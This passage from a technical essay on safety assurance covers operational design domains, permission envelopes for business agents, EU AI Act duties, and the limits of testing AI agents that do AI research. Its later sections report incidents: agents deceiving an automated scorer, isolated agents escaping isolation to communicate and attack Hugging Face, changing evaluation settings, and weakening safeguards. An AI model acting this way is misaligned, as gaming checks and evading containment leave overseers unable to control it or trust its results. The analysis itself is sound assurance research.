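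That comparison covers only the work after a user's last message, and a realistic response can still be wrong. If the imitator gets 1 response in 100 wrong, a session with 300 tool calls has a 95 per cent chance of at least one error. After an error, the agent may do something it would never have done in use. The original session also helps less when the new agent takes a different route. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it acted in unwanted ways, and concluded that evaluations should match the range and length of real tasks.

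### What is new

Users and attackers adapt to ordinary software too. Telephone companies that advertised new services changed how people used their exchanges, and in 1993 Littlewood and colleagues wrote about how attackers learn. Reliability engineers coped by measuring use again after each change and leaving deliberate attacks to security specialists, and developers of general-purpose AI can do the same.

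Users adapt to both telephone exchanges and language models, but their new uses are harder to anticipate with a language model. A telephone exchange needs a new function before customers can use it for something new, so its makers usually know which tests to add. People can start using a better language model for new kinds of work without any new function, and its developer may find out only from the logs. The argument against relying on past attacks applies equally to language models and bank computers, although attackers can try far more against a model that accepts any text.

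Test recognition also has a precedent. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. But engineers wrote that software deliberately, and anyone who read the code could find the part responsible. A language model learns to recognise tests in training, without anyone programming it to, and no inspector can yet rule out the ability, or its effect on behaviour, by examining the model. At Sizewell B, the simulator had to produce realistic sensor readings, but the engineers did not have to worry that the software would detect a flaw in them and behave better for the test.

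## Restricting a general-purpose model to defined tasks and permissions

Nobody can list everything people will ask of a general-purpose model, but a company building a product on one can decide what the product is for and what it may do. A billing assistant that can open only the current customer's account has far fewer ways to cause harm than the same model with access to every account. How much an assessor can claim about the assistant depends on how well those restrictions hold.

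### An operational design domain for AI

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed giving AI systems of every kind an operational design domain like those of automated vehicles. Khlaaf objected to audits that examine a model's general properties without considering where people will use it. The same fault can have very different consequences depending on the setting. For example, an invented quotation that is a nuisance in a brainstorming session may be a disaster in a court filing.

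Evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task would be intractable, so Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. The proposed operational design domain has five groups of attributes.

| Attribute | What it covers | Examples |
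|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Law, health, finance, journalism |
| Users and agents | People who use the system, work on it or appear in its data | End users, data labellers, human reviewers |
| Vector | The parts through which harm can arise or spread | Sensors, training data, interfaces |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system might harm more than others | Age, disability, language, race |
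| Assets | Things the organisation needs to protect | Data, computing equipment, money |

Assessors work through these attributes looking for hazards, then rate each hazard by its severity and probability. A car can leave the motorway it was designed for, but some of these attributes don't describe conditions that a system can leave. For a recruitment system, the entry "disability" is a reminder to ask how the system treats disabled applicants. The list is therefore more useful for finding risks than as a boundary that software could enforce.

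It also contains no frequencies, and Khlaaf leaves estimating probabilities to later research. Khlaaf doubts that the statistics of random hardware failures apply to software, because software fails through design mistakes. But an assessor can still estimate how often people's requests will expose those mistakes if the use is narrow enough to have an operational profile.

### Safety in a context and safety of the model

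McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two approaches to safety. In the traditional approach, "downstream" safety, engineers assess a product in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its grip force because frail residents may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important safeguard for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. "Upstream" safety concerns the model itself, such as whether it could explain how to make a bomb or evade human control.

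Even a simple component is hard to assess without knowing how it will be used. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone or in several other arrangements. Analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual car. They note that safety engineers often aim for less than one dangerous failure per million hours, while attempts to defeat a model's safeguards can have success rates in the tens of per cent. They argue that nobody can judge whether such a rate is acceptable without knowing what the model is for.

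AI developers reply that some dangers come from what a model can do, whatever its intended use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a medical-advice product does not need instructions on making chemical weapons from its language model, so its builders should make it impossible to request them. This protects against misuse of that product, but it does not restrict anyone who reaches the same model through a different product or steals a copy. McDermid and colleagues compare the theft of a model to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, fuel and hydraulic lines. Engineers analyse such events separately because the damage spreads far beyond the part that failed.

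An assessor therefore needs both kinds of evidence. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single safety case with separate arguments for the general-purpose model, for any model trained for a specific purpose and for the whole system around them. Evidence about the model helps a product's assessor once it is turned into a specific question. For example, McDermid and colleagues would have the assessor ask whether a car developed for French roads will misread German road signs, since "the model may fail under distribution shift" is too vague to act on.

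### Envelopes for business agents

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an envelope that software could check at each step of an agent's work. It consists of permitted actions Π, permitted subject areas Σ, safety rules Φ that must always hold, regulations Γ and a level of autonomy. If the agent takes action aᵢ in situation sᵢ, its work stays within the envelope when, at every step i,

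**aᵢ is in Π, the subject of sᵢ is in Σ, and every rule in Φ and Γ holds**

In one example, an agent that monitors a bank for money laundering may flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report or pass a case to staff. It may not approve loans or trade. Its subject areas are money laundering, identity checks and sanctions. One safety rule forbids it from telling customers that it has reported them.

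An agent can stay within its permissions and still do its job badly. Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, alongside the normal process. The agent did only what it was allowed to do and handled 27 new-customer cases correctly, but it missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names.

Tuan and Sanyal therefore also generate tests from a formal description of the industry and its rules. They compared this method with three other ways of having a language model write tests. The first gave the model only the agent's role and industry, the second added a range of imagined users, and the third supplied text extracts from the industry description. Each method produced 15 sets of 30 tests, for 1,800 tests in all. The researchers checked how many of 125 legal requirements the tests covered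 and how many of 25 planted faults they exposed.

| Basis for the tests | Legal requirements covered | Planted faults exposed when run |
|---|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Imagined users | 33% | 53% |
| Extracts of text | 45% | 57% |
| Formal description | 48% | 40% |

The formal description gave the best coverage, but only its lead over the imagined users was statistically significant. It also exposed the fewest faults, although the differences in whether a test set contained a suitable test for each fault could be due to chance. Covering more rules apparently does not guarantee catching more faults. These figures measure the quality of the tests, not the safety of any agent, and a language model did the grading.

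Tuan and Sanyal would approve an agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its tests and send one that passes between 80 and 95 per cent to a person for review. This is a poor rule for dangerous work, because the 5 per cent of failures might include telling a suspect that someone has reported them to the police.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, avoid this problem by setting *floors*, conditions that an agent must meet however well it does on average. Their draft standard covers one deployed agent at a time and records four things:

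- how much the agent does without a person, on a scale of five tiers
- its operational design domain, including the use, the data, the customers and the country
- which of 12 classes of action it may take and which it may not, from reading data to moving money and creating other agents
- which of 55 listed controls surround it.

Hsu and colleagues name 52 candidate uses in finance, from answering customers' questions to preparing reports for regulators. That is far fewer than the thousands of tasks people give chatbots, but each use has many versions, depending on the customers, data, country and consequences of failure. They expect the list to grow.

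Hsu and colleagues also describe company platforms on which staff build their own agents. The payments company Stripe has one with more than a thousand skills and tools. Such a platform's domain is open by design, so they would certify only that no agent on it can exceed certain permissions, not that any agent does good work. Nobody has yet published test results for their scheme as a whole.

### A billing agent, worked through

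Suppose a telephone company lets its customer-service model credit customers' accounts. The company could use Hsu and colleagues' format to describe the model as an agent that handles billing disputes from household customers in one country and passes difficult cases to staff. The details below are invented.

| What the company lists | What enforces it | What the company tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads only the current customer's account | Login credentials that open no other account | Attempts to open other accounts |
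| Credits of up to 50 euros per customer per month, and 5,000 euros a day in total | The payment software | Credits of 50.00 and 50.01 euros, simultaneous requests, a 90-euro credit split in two |
| No bank transfers or changes of address | The agent has no tool for either | A search of every tool for another route |
| Billing disputes only | A classifier that screens each message | Real conversations, borderline requests, disguised requests |
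| Advice that matches company policy | Instructions to the model and checks by staff on a sample | Random conversations, marked by experts |
| Threats of legal action go to staff | A classifier and a staffed queue | Missed cases, and the time until somebody answers |

The limits on credits hold whatever customers ask for, so an assessor can state the maximum loss without an operational profile. If the payment software works, the company can lose at most 5,000 euros a day through wrong credits, even if the model makes a mistake in every conversation. Without the total limit, 100,000 customers could together receive 5 million euros a month without anyone exceeding the individual limit.

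The company might also require staff to approve large credits. Hsu and colleagues want evidence that staff actually review the proposals, such as how long they take and how often they reject or change one. If the logs show that staff approve everything automatically, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Testers can plant harmless wrong proposals and count how many the staff catch. If 3 per cent of the agent's proposals are wrong and staff catch 60 per cent of those, 1.2 per cent of all proposals will be wrong credits that staff approve.

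A minimum requirement might be that the agent never reveals another customer's data. By the 3/p rule, 300 test conversations without a disclosure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the disclosure rate is below about 1 in 100. Login credentials that block access to other customers' data give much stronger protection, because the model can't reveal data it can't obtain. Hsu and colleagues list how many times to repeat a test as a question for further research.

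In the sample profiles, a test result stays valid for one month or until a material change to the model, its tools or its controls, whichever comes first. A new version of the model can therefore void the test results for its advice without changing the payment software's 50-euro limit. The company could then retest the advice and keep most of its evidence about the limit.

### Limits on actions and limits on meaning

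Ordinary software can compare a number with 50 or check whether a tool is on a list. It can't apply a simple rule to decide whether a message like "I couldn't pay because I've been ill. Can I take these two medicines together?" is about billing. For that, the company needs a classifier, usually another AI model, with its own failure rate.

Suppose the classifier blocks 95 per cent of requests about other subjects and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of billing disputes. The effect on 100,000 conversations depends on what people ask.

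| Share of requests about other subjects | Billing disputes wrongly blocked | Other requests that get through | Their share of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 980 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 800 | 1,000 | 1.2% |

Without the classifier, 2 per cent of the agent's work would be on untested subjects, which could raise the overall failure rate by up to 2 percentage points. The classifier initially reduces that possible increase to 0.1 points. But if people discover that the billing agent will also do their homework, its untested work can grow twelvefold, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

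By the 3/p rule, the classifier would have to block about 3,000 off-topic requests in a row to support a limit of 1 miss in 1,000. Those requests would have to be a fair sample of everything unrelated to billing that people might ask the agent. The company restricted the agent because it could not list all such requests, so measuring the classifier's accuracy brings back the original problem. The company can sample the requests that ordinary customers send, but attackers will look for requests that the classifier misses.

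A second classifier may share the first one's mistakes, as separately written programs often do. Suppose each misses 5 per cent of unwanted requests. If the second misses half of those the first missed, 2.5 per cent will pass both, compared with 0.25 per cent if their mistakes were independent. McDermid and colleagues warn that two AI models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations.

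Published results show a similar contrast between rules about actions and rules about meaning. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites Agent-C, a system that expresses rules about the order of an agent's actions in formal logic. Agents using it followed those rules perfectly in simulated retail and airline tasks. Another system, ShieldAgent, extracts its rules from written policies and scored 90.1 per cent on a measure of how many relevant rules it finds. The two systems were tested differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. Following the rules perfectly also doesn't mean the agents gave good answers.

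Limits on actions also fail to prevent some harms. Several harmless permissions can combine into a harmful one. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, a second that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it, none of which could complete the transaction alone. An agent that can only talk can still do damage that no limit on credits would prevent, for example by wrongly telling a customer that a disputed bill no longer needs paying.

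### When a guarantee stops at the boundary

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. For example, a care-home robot is told to visit three rooms. Before it moves, one layer of checks tests its plan against the instructions, the rules and residents' privacy. A second layer examines the surroundings and removes one room from the plan because it is closed for a medical procedure. A third controls the robot's speed and force while it works.

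Write U, O and F for the events that these layers do their jobs on a given task. The chance that the whole task is safe is

**P(U) · P(O given U) · P(F given U and O)**

If assessors know only that each of the three layers succeeds 99 per cent of the time, they can still claim at least 97 per cent overall, whether or not the layers fail independently, because the chances of failure add up to at most 3 per cent.

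The second layer also checks whether the robot is inside its operational design domain, because the guarantees of the later layers don't hold outside it. Suppose the robot stays inside its domain on 98 per cent of tasks and works safely on 99.9 per cent of those. An assessor can claim safe operation on only 97.9 per cent of all tasks, since the robot's safety outside the domain is unknown. Even perfect performance inside the domain would raise that figure only to 98 per cent, so a better check at the boundary would help more.

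Bensalem and colleagues make a theoretical argument and report no experiment. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate these probabilities for language-model agents, because each step depends on the ones before it. Developers who replace the model can keep the structure of checks but need to measure the probabilities again. For an agent that only handles text, the third layer would need a different function, since there is no speed or force to control.

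### Guards and very small domains

Bloomfield and Rushby want to place as little trust as possible in the AI itself. They recommend surrounding it with *guards*, separate and preferably simpler systems that can block or override it. Nuclear plants use similar layers of defence. One system runs the plant, another steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if it exceeds them. The shutdown system provides the assurance of safety, and the other two make shutdowns rare.

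Simple guards tend to be crude. Radar with emergency braking suits slow traffic, but on a fast road it may act late or stop the car unnecessarily. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest dividing driving into very small domains, which they call *micro-ODDs*, each with its own guard. On a fast road, the guard might use cameras to look further ahead and reduce the car's speed. Another component has to detect which micro-ODD the car is in. It needs strong assurance too, although its task may be simple enough to do without AI.

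The telephone company could apply the same idea to credits. If the agent concludes that a customer paid for the same item twice, ordinary software can look for two matching charges before it releases the money. If the agent cancels a late fee, the software can compare the payment date with the due date. The transaction code identifies which check to use, so the software doesn't have to interpret the conversation. If an independent check confirms the model's conclusion, it doesn't matter how the model reached it. A credit for "poor service" has no such check, so the company could send those cases to staff.

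Bloomfield and Rushby consider guards on meaning much weaker because they often lack the necessary context. For example, someone improving their English and someone hiding plagiarism might send identical requests to rewrite an essay. Safeguards inside the model have a further weakness. They depend on the same interpretation of the request as the answer does, so an error in that interpretation may affect both.

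Better models may not remove the need for outside guards. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Philip Koopman about two systems that each fail once in a million demands. One has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands. The other has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion demands. After a billion demands, nearly all the faults in the first system will have appeared, and developers can repair them. Only about 1 per cent of those in the second will have appeared, so repairing them would hardly change its failure rate. A guard that limits the harm from any wrong action also works against faults that nobody has found.

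### Intended purpose in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates many AI systems according to their *intended purpose*. This is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in instructions, sales material and technical documents. It resembles an operational design domain in that the provider writes it and much of the assessment depends on it.

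Under the Act, a system is generally high-risk if it is intended for purposes such as judging people's creditworthiness or choosing job applicants. Its provider must then assess the risks of the intended use and of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use outside the intended purpose that could be expected from people's ordinary behaviour. The provider must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds that suit its purpose, but the Act does not set those thresholds. Hsu and colleagues object that the Act leaves the reliability of a deployed agent unmeasured and requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy.

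Separate rules cover general-purpose models, whatever their eventual use. Developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The two sets of rules roughly match McDermid and colleagues' distinction between safety in a context and safety of the model.

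The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those duties to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Companies should check the text in force for the dates that apply to them.

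Legal responsibility for a system can shift when its purpose changes. Suppose the telephone company bought its billing agent from a supplier and then began using it to judge which customers are creditworthy. That use would make the agent a high-risk system, and the telephone company would take on the provider's legal duties. The supplier would no longer count as the provider for that use, but would normally have to cooperate and hand over technical information. It could avoid handing over its documentation if it had clearly stated that the agent must not be turned into a high-risk system. A written restriction can therefore affect who is responsible even if no software enforces it.

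Customers can also change what the agent does without any decision by the company. They might start asking the billing agent which of their debts to pay first. The documented intended purpose would stay the same while the operational profile changed. Once such requests appear regularly in its logs, the company would struggle to argue that they were unforeseeable.

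## Whether AI systems that do AI research have a definable operating envelope

A telephone company can write down in advance what its billing agent may do, because it knows what a billing dispute is. AI laboratories also use agents in their own research on building better AI, where the agents write code, start experiments, monitor training runs and fix what breaks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August these agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

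A laboratory could limit an AI research agent to tasks on which the laboratory has tested it, which works only if the tasks stay the same long enough to test them. The laboratory could also limit the agent's computing power, network access and permissions, which works only if the agent can't get past the limits.

### Research work that can be tabulated

Much research work is repetitive. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share.

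OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents succeeded without human help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A team's overall success rate therefore depends on its mix of tasks.

| Monitoring tasks | Serving-code tasks | Overall success rate |
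|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 30.4% |

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles that would record this kind of unevenness for each frontier model. An assessor could combine such a profile with a team's mix of tasks, as with the invoice program.

The result also depends on how the laboratory counts work. OpenAI's breakdown by phase counts tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes, while Anthropic's index of Claude's research work weights tasks by human working time. Suppose an agent does 100 one-minute checks on training runs and one four-hour coding job, and its success rate on each kind of task matches OpenAI's. It succeeds on 78 per cent of its work if every task counts equally, but on 41 per cent if tasks are weighted by human time.

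OpenAI used another AI system, an agent, as the oracle that classified task outcomes. The company's September figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a classifier left out a quarter of all tasks and counted 46 per cent of the rest as successes, the true success rate could be between about 35 and 60 per cent.

None of these figures measures how often agents fail dangerously. An agent that gives up on a piece of serving code does no harm, but one that misses a fault in a training run may waste weeks of computing.

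Of the research jobs an AI system might do, monitoring probably comes closest to having a definable operating envelope. The agent reads logs and raises alarms, and it needs no permission to change anything. The laboratory can test it on records of past runs and often learns later whether a run was healthy. Even so, researchers keep changing their training methods, and a new method may produce faults that look different in the logs.

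### Limits that hold for any task

If a laboratory gives an agent eight AI chips for 24 hours, the agent can use at most 192 chip-hours, whether it is tuning an old model or trying a new idea. An agent with read-only access to a code repository can't change the code. These limits, like the 50-euro limit on the billing agent's credits, need no operational profile.

Restricting one model can shift work to others. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and the company restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI thinks researchers probably moved some of their training and experiments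 to those models. If so, a profile of the other models' use in July would have been out of date by the middle of August.

### Why the mix of tasks keeps changing

Customers dispute the same kinds of bill every month, but researchers have less reason to repeat an experiment once they know the result. Most experiments still involve familiar steps, such as writing code, starting a run and plotting the results, so a broad list of tasks may look complete even though it misses the new ways those steps are combined. An agent that has set up a thousand training runs correctly may still misconfigure one that uses a new method.

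Automation also changes the mix of tasks. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, which gives researchers a reason to try agents on those tasks next. OpenAI already sees its researchers delegating longer and higher-level work. By Anthropic's index, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision.

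OpenAI's estimated success rates for coding agents rose quickly over a similar period. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not explain all of the increase. In principle, a change in the mix of tasks could produce the whole increase. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 60 per cent on easy tasks and 10 per cent on hard ones. The overall rate would still rise from 23 to 46 per cent if the share of easy tasks rose from 26 to 72 per cent. Researchers may instead have handed over harder tasks, in which case the agents improved by more than the table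 shows. An assessor would need success rates on a fixed set of tasks to distinguish these possibilities.

The system that OpenAI measured also includes people. In the six months before its September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A success rate for an agent working with an experienced researcher does not apply to the same agent working alone overnight.

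### Tests that go out of date

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's 50 per cent *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year. If an assessor takes 3.6 months to design, run and mark a set of tests, researchers may be delegating tasks twice as long by the time the results are ready.

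A laboratory might let agents take on tasks a little longer than those they have passed, but it would need to know how much harder the longer tasks are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that permitted tasks twice as long as the tested ones would therefore allow a small increase in difficulty at some lengths and a large one at others.

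The horizons themselves are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, allows for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

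Benchmark tasks may also differ from the work inside a laboratory. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. The estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The comparison is indirect, because Naam converts scores on another index into METR's time horizons and the companies judge success in their own ways. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a limit for real projects.

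Long tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of their time and could easily cost over a million dollars. If an agent passed all 50, an assessor could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails on less than about 6 per cent of such tasks. To show that it fails on less than 1 in 1,000, the agent would have to pass about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and at the same price the human attempts would cost some 60 million dollars. An assessor who wants only a failure rate does not need the human attempts, but still has to find 3,000 realistic projects and judge the results.

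Tasks that can be checked automatically are easier to mark, but they leave out much of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer, and cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. An agent's results on checkable tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well it chooses research directions.

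### When the agent helps build its successor

Some of an agent's work goes into the model that will replace it. For example, OpenAI staff credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. Test results for the old model do not carry over to the new one. If a one-line change can mean restarting an evaluation from zero, then training a new model should too, since the old and new models can't be compared line by line to show what stayed the same.

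When models improve faster, developers have less time to use each test result before a new model replaces the one tested. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI assistance probably explains most of the speed-up. A laboratory might, for instance, start using a new model every eight weeks and test each one during its first four weeks of use. It would then have test results for its current model half the time. If it replaced its models every four weeks, each set of results would arrive just as the tested model was replaced.

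Outside assessors are further behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when the data include its internal models, and that only the data on public models could support a case that the rate of progress is unchanged. METR's 27-hour figure is for public models, so the agents doing a laboratory's own research may already handle longer tasks. METR saw some of the internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

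### Checking each output instead of the agent

A laboratory could stop trying to certify the agent and check everything it produces. If a computer has verified every step of a mathematical proof, nobody needs to know how often the author makes mistakes. How well this works for other outputs depends on the check. Suppose a share w of an agent's outputs are wrong, and the check lets through a share m of the wrong outputs and all the right ones. Then

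**share of accepted outputs that are wrong = w · m / (w · m + 1 − w)**

The table applies this to agents with OpenAI's two success rates.

| Agent's success rate | Wrong among accepted, if the check misses 1 wrong output in 1,000 | Wrong among accepted, if the check misses 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0.03% | 5% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 37.5% |

With the strict check, even the poor agent's accepted work is almost always right, so its failure rate mainly affects the cost. With the weak check, more than a third of the poor agent's accepted work is wrong, so the assessor needs to know the agent's failure rate.

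These figures assume one try per output. If a task is impossible and the agent may keep submitting answers, any answer that eventually passes is wrong. A check that misses 1 wrong answer in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of passing at least one of 1,000 independent wrong answers. Agents may also attack the check itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 in which agents, many of them given unintentionally impossible tasks, worked together on ways to deceive the automated scorer.

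On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. A program that checks every step of a proof would reject an error like this, which human readers would otherwise have to find.

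Testers can partly check agents' work on software. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report in which agents updated and sped up ageing scientific programs, and much of the human work moved from writing code to verifying results. When an agent only makes a program faster, testers can compare the new version's outputs with the old one's, but a new analysis has no earlier version to compare against.

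The volume of work limits what people can review. An agent workload of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher is about 46 hours of work a day. A researcher who spends two hours a day on review has less than three minutes for each hour of agents' work.

Many research outputs, such as a recommendation about which idea to pursue or a new test of whether a model is safe, have no reliable check. The most important output, a successor model, can't be certified by inspection either. An assessor has to test it, and because it is also a general-purpose model, its use presents the same difficulties as the old model's. Checking the finished product also misses any damage an agent does while producing it.

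### Limits that depend on a boundary

If nobody can list the tasks or check the outputs, a laboratory can still rely on limits to the system's computing power, network access and permissions. Any claim about the operating envelope then depends on those limits holding. METR found that in the July evaluation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. It has also reported that agents changed evaluation settings in that infrastructure. EconoTimes, citing a later OpenAI incident report, writes that two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic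 behaviour.

These incidents affect the evidence as well as the protection. The formula for the probability of failure assumes that the tested system can't alter the oracle. An agent that can change an evaluation's settings can also change the result an assessor would use to judge it.

Tests of agents that share information are not independent either. If the results of 1,200 agents have a correlation of only 0.1, they are equivalent to about ten independent tests by the earlier formula for grouped tests. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked their own tasks on experiments that gathered information for the rest. The group needs to be tested as a whole, as with the Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout.

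A boundary also has a failure rate, which matters more as the number of agents grows. Suppose each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaching the boundary. Over 30,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one breach is 26 per cent. The evaluation in July involved tens of thousands of agents. If one of them finds a way through and can share it with the others, later runs are no longer independent and the risk of further breaches is much higher.

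Ordinary runs are weak evidence that a boundary holds, because most agents never try to cross it. A better test is to have the strongest available model deliberately try to cross it, and the laboratory has to repeat this test for each stronger model. Simple boundaries are easier to test. A laboratory can more easily establish that a computer has no internet connection than that an agent with a connection will use it only for approved purposes. Similarly, a car can avoid all freeways more reliably than it can recognise a closed lane.

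### How laboratories' limits compare with an operational design domain

OpenAI now applies different limits to a model during research, internal deployment to staff and external deployment to customers, with a review before the model moves from one stage to the next (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

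| Automated vehicles | OpenAI's frontier models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A written list of roads, weather and traffic | Stages with different access and safeguards | The stages limit access more than they define tasks |
| Monitoring for conditions outside the domain | Monitoring of agents and tests of containment | Agents may try to evade or alter the monitoring |
| A minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside | A halt to the model's output | A halt does not undo actions already taken |
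| Evidence before the domain widens | A review before each new stage | Neither practice has an agreed failure rate for approval |

The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order to halt. If 1,000 agents each act every five seconds, they can take another 7,000 actions in that time. A delay in noticing the problem can matter far more. The agents in the July evaluation began using their main message board on 8 July and were still using it on 13 July, so a fast halt would have helped only once somebody had noticed the problem. Some jobs are also safer to stop than others. A halted training run may lose a few hours of computing, but an agent halted partway through changing a live system could leave that system broken.

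OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company calls full safety cases an aspiration. It accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

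Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. The value of the wait depends on how testers use it. If they run the model under research conditions for all 14 days and see no serious failure, then by Littlewood and Strigini's rule, an assessor who started from ignorance would give it an even chance of another 14 days without one, and only about a 13 per cent chance of another 90. Running many copies would provide more experience but could still miss failures that take a month to develop. The laboratory also needs reason to think that research will resemble the tests before it widens a system's use.

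METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how much such judgements can depend on a model's limited capabilities. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

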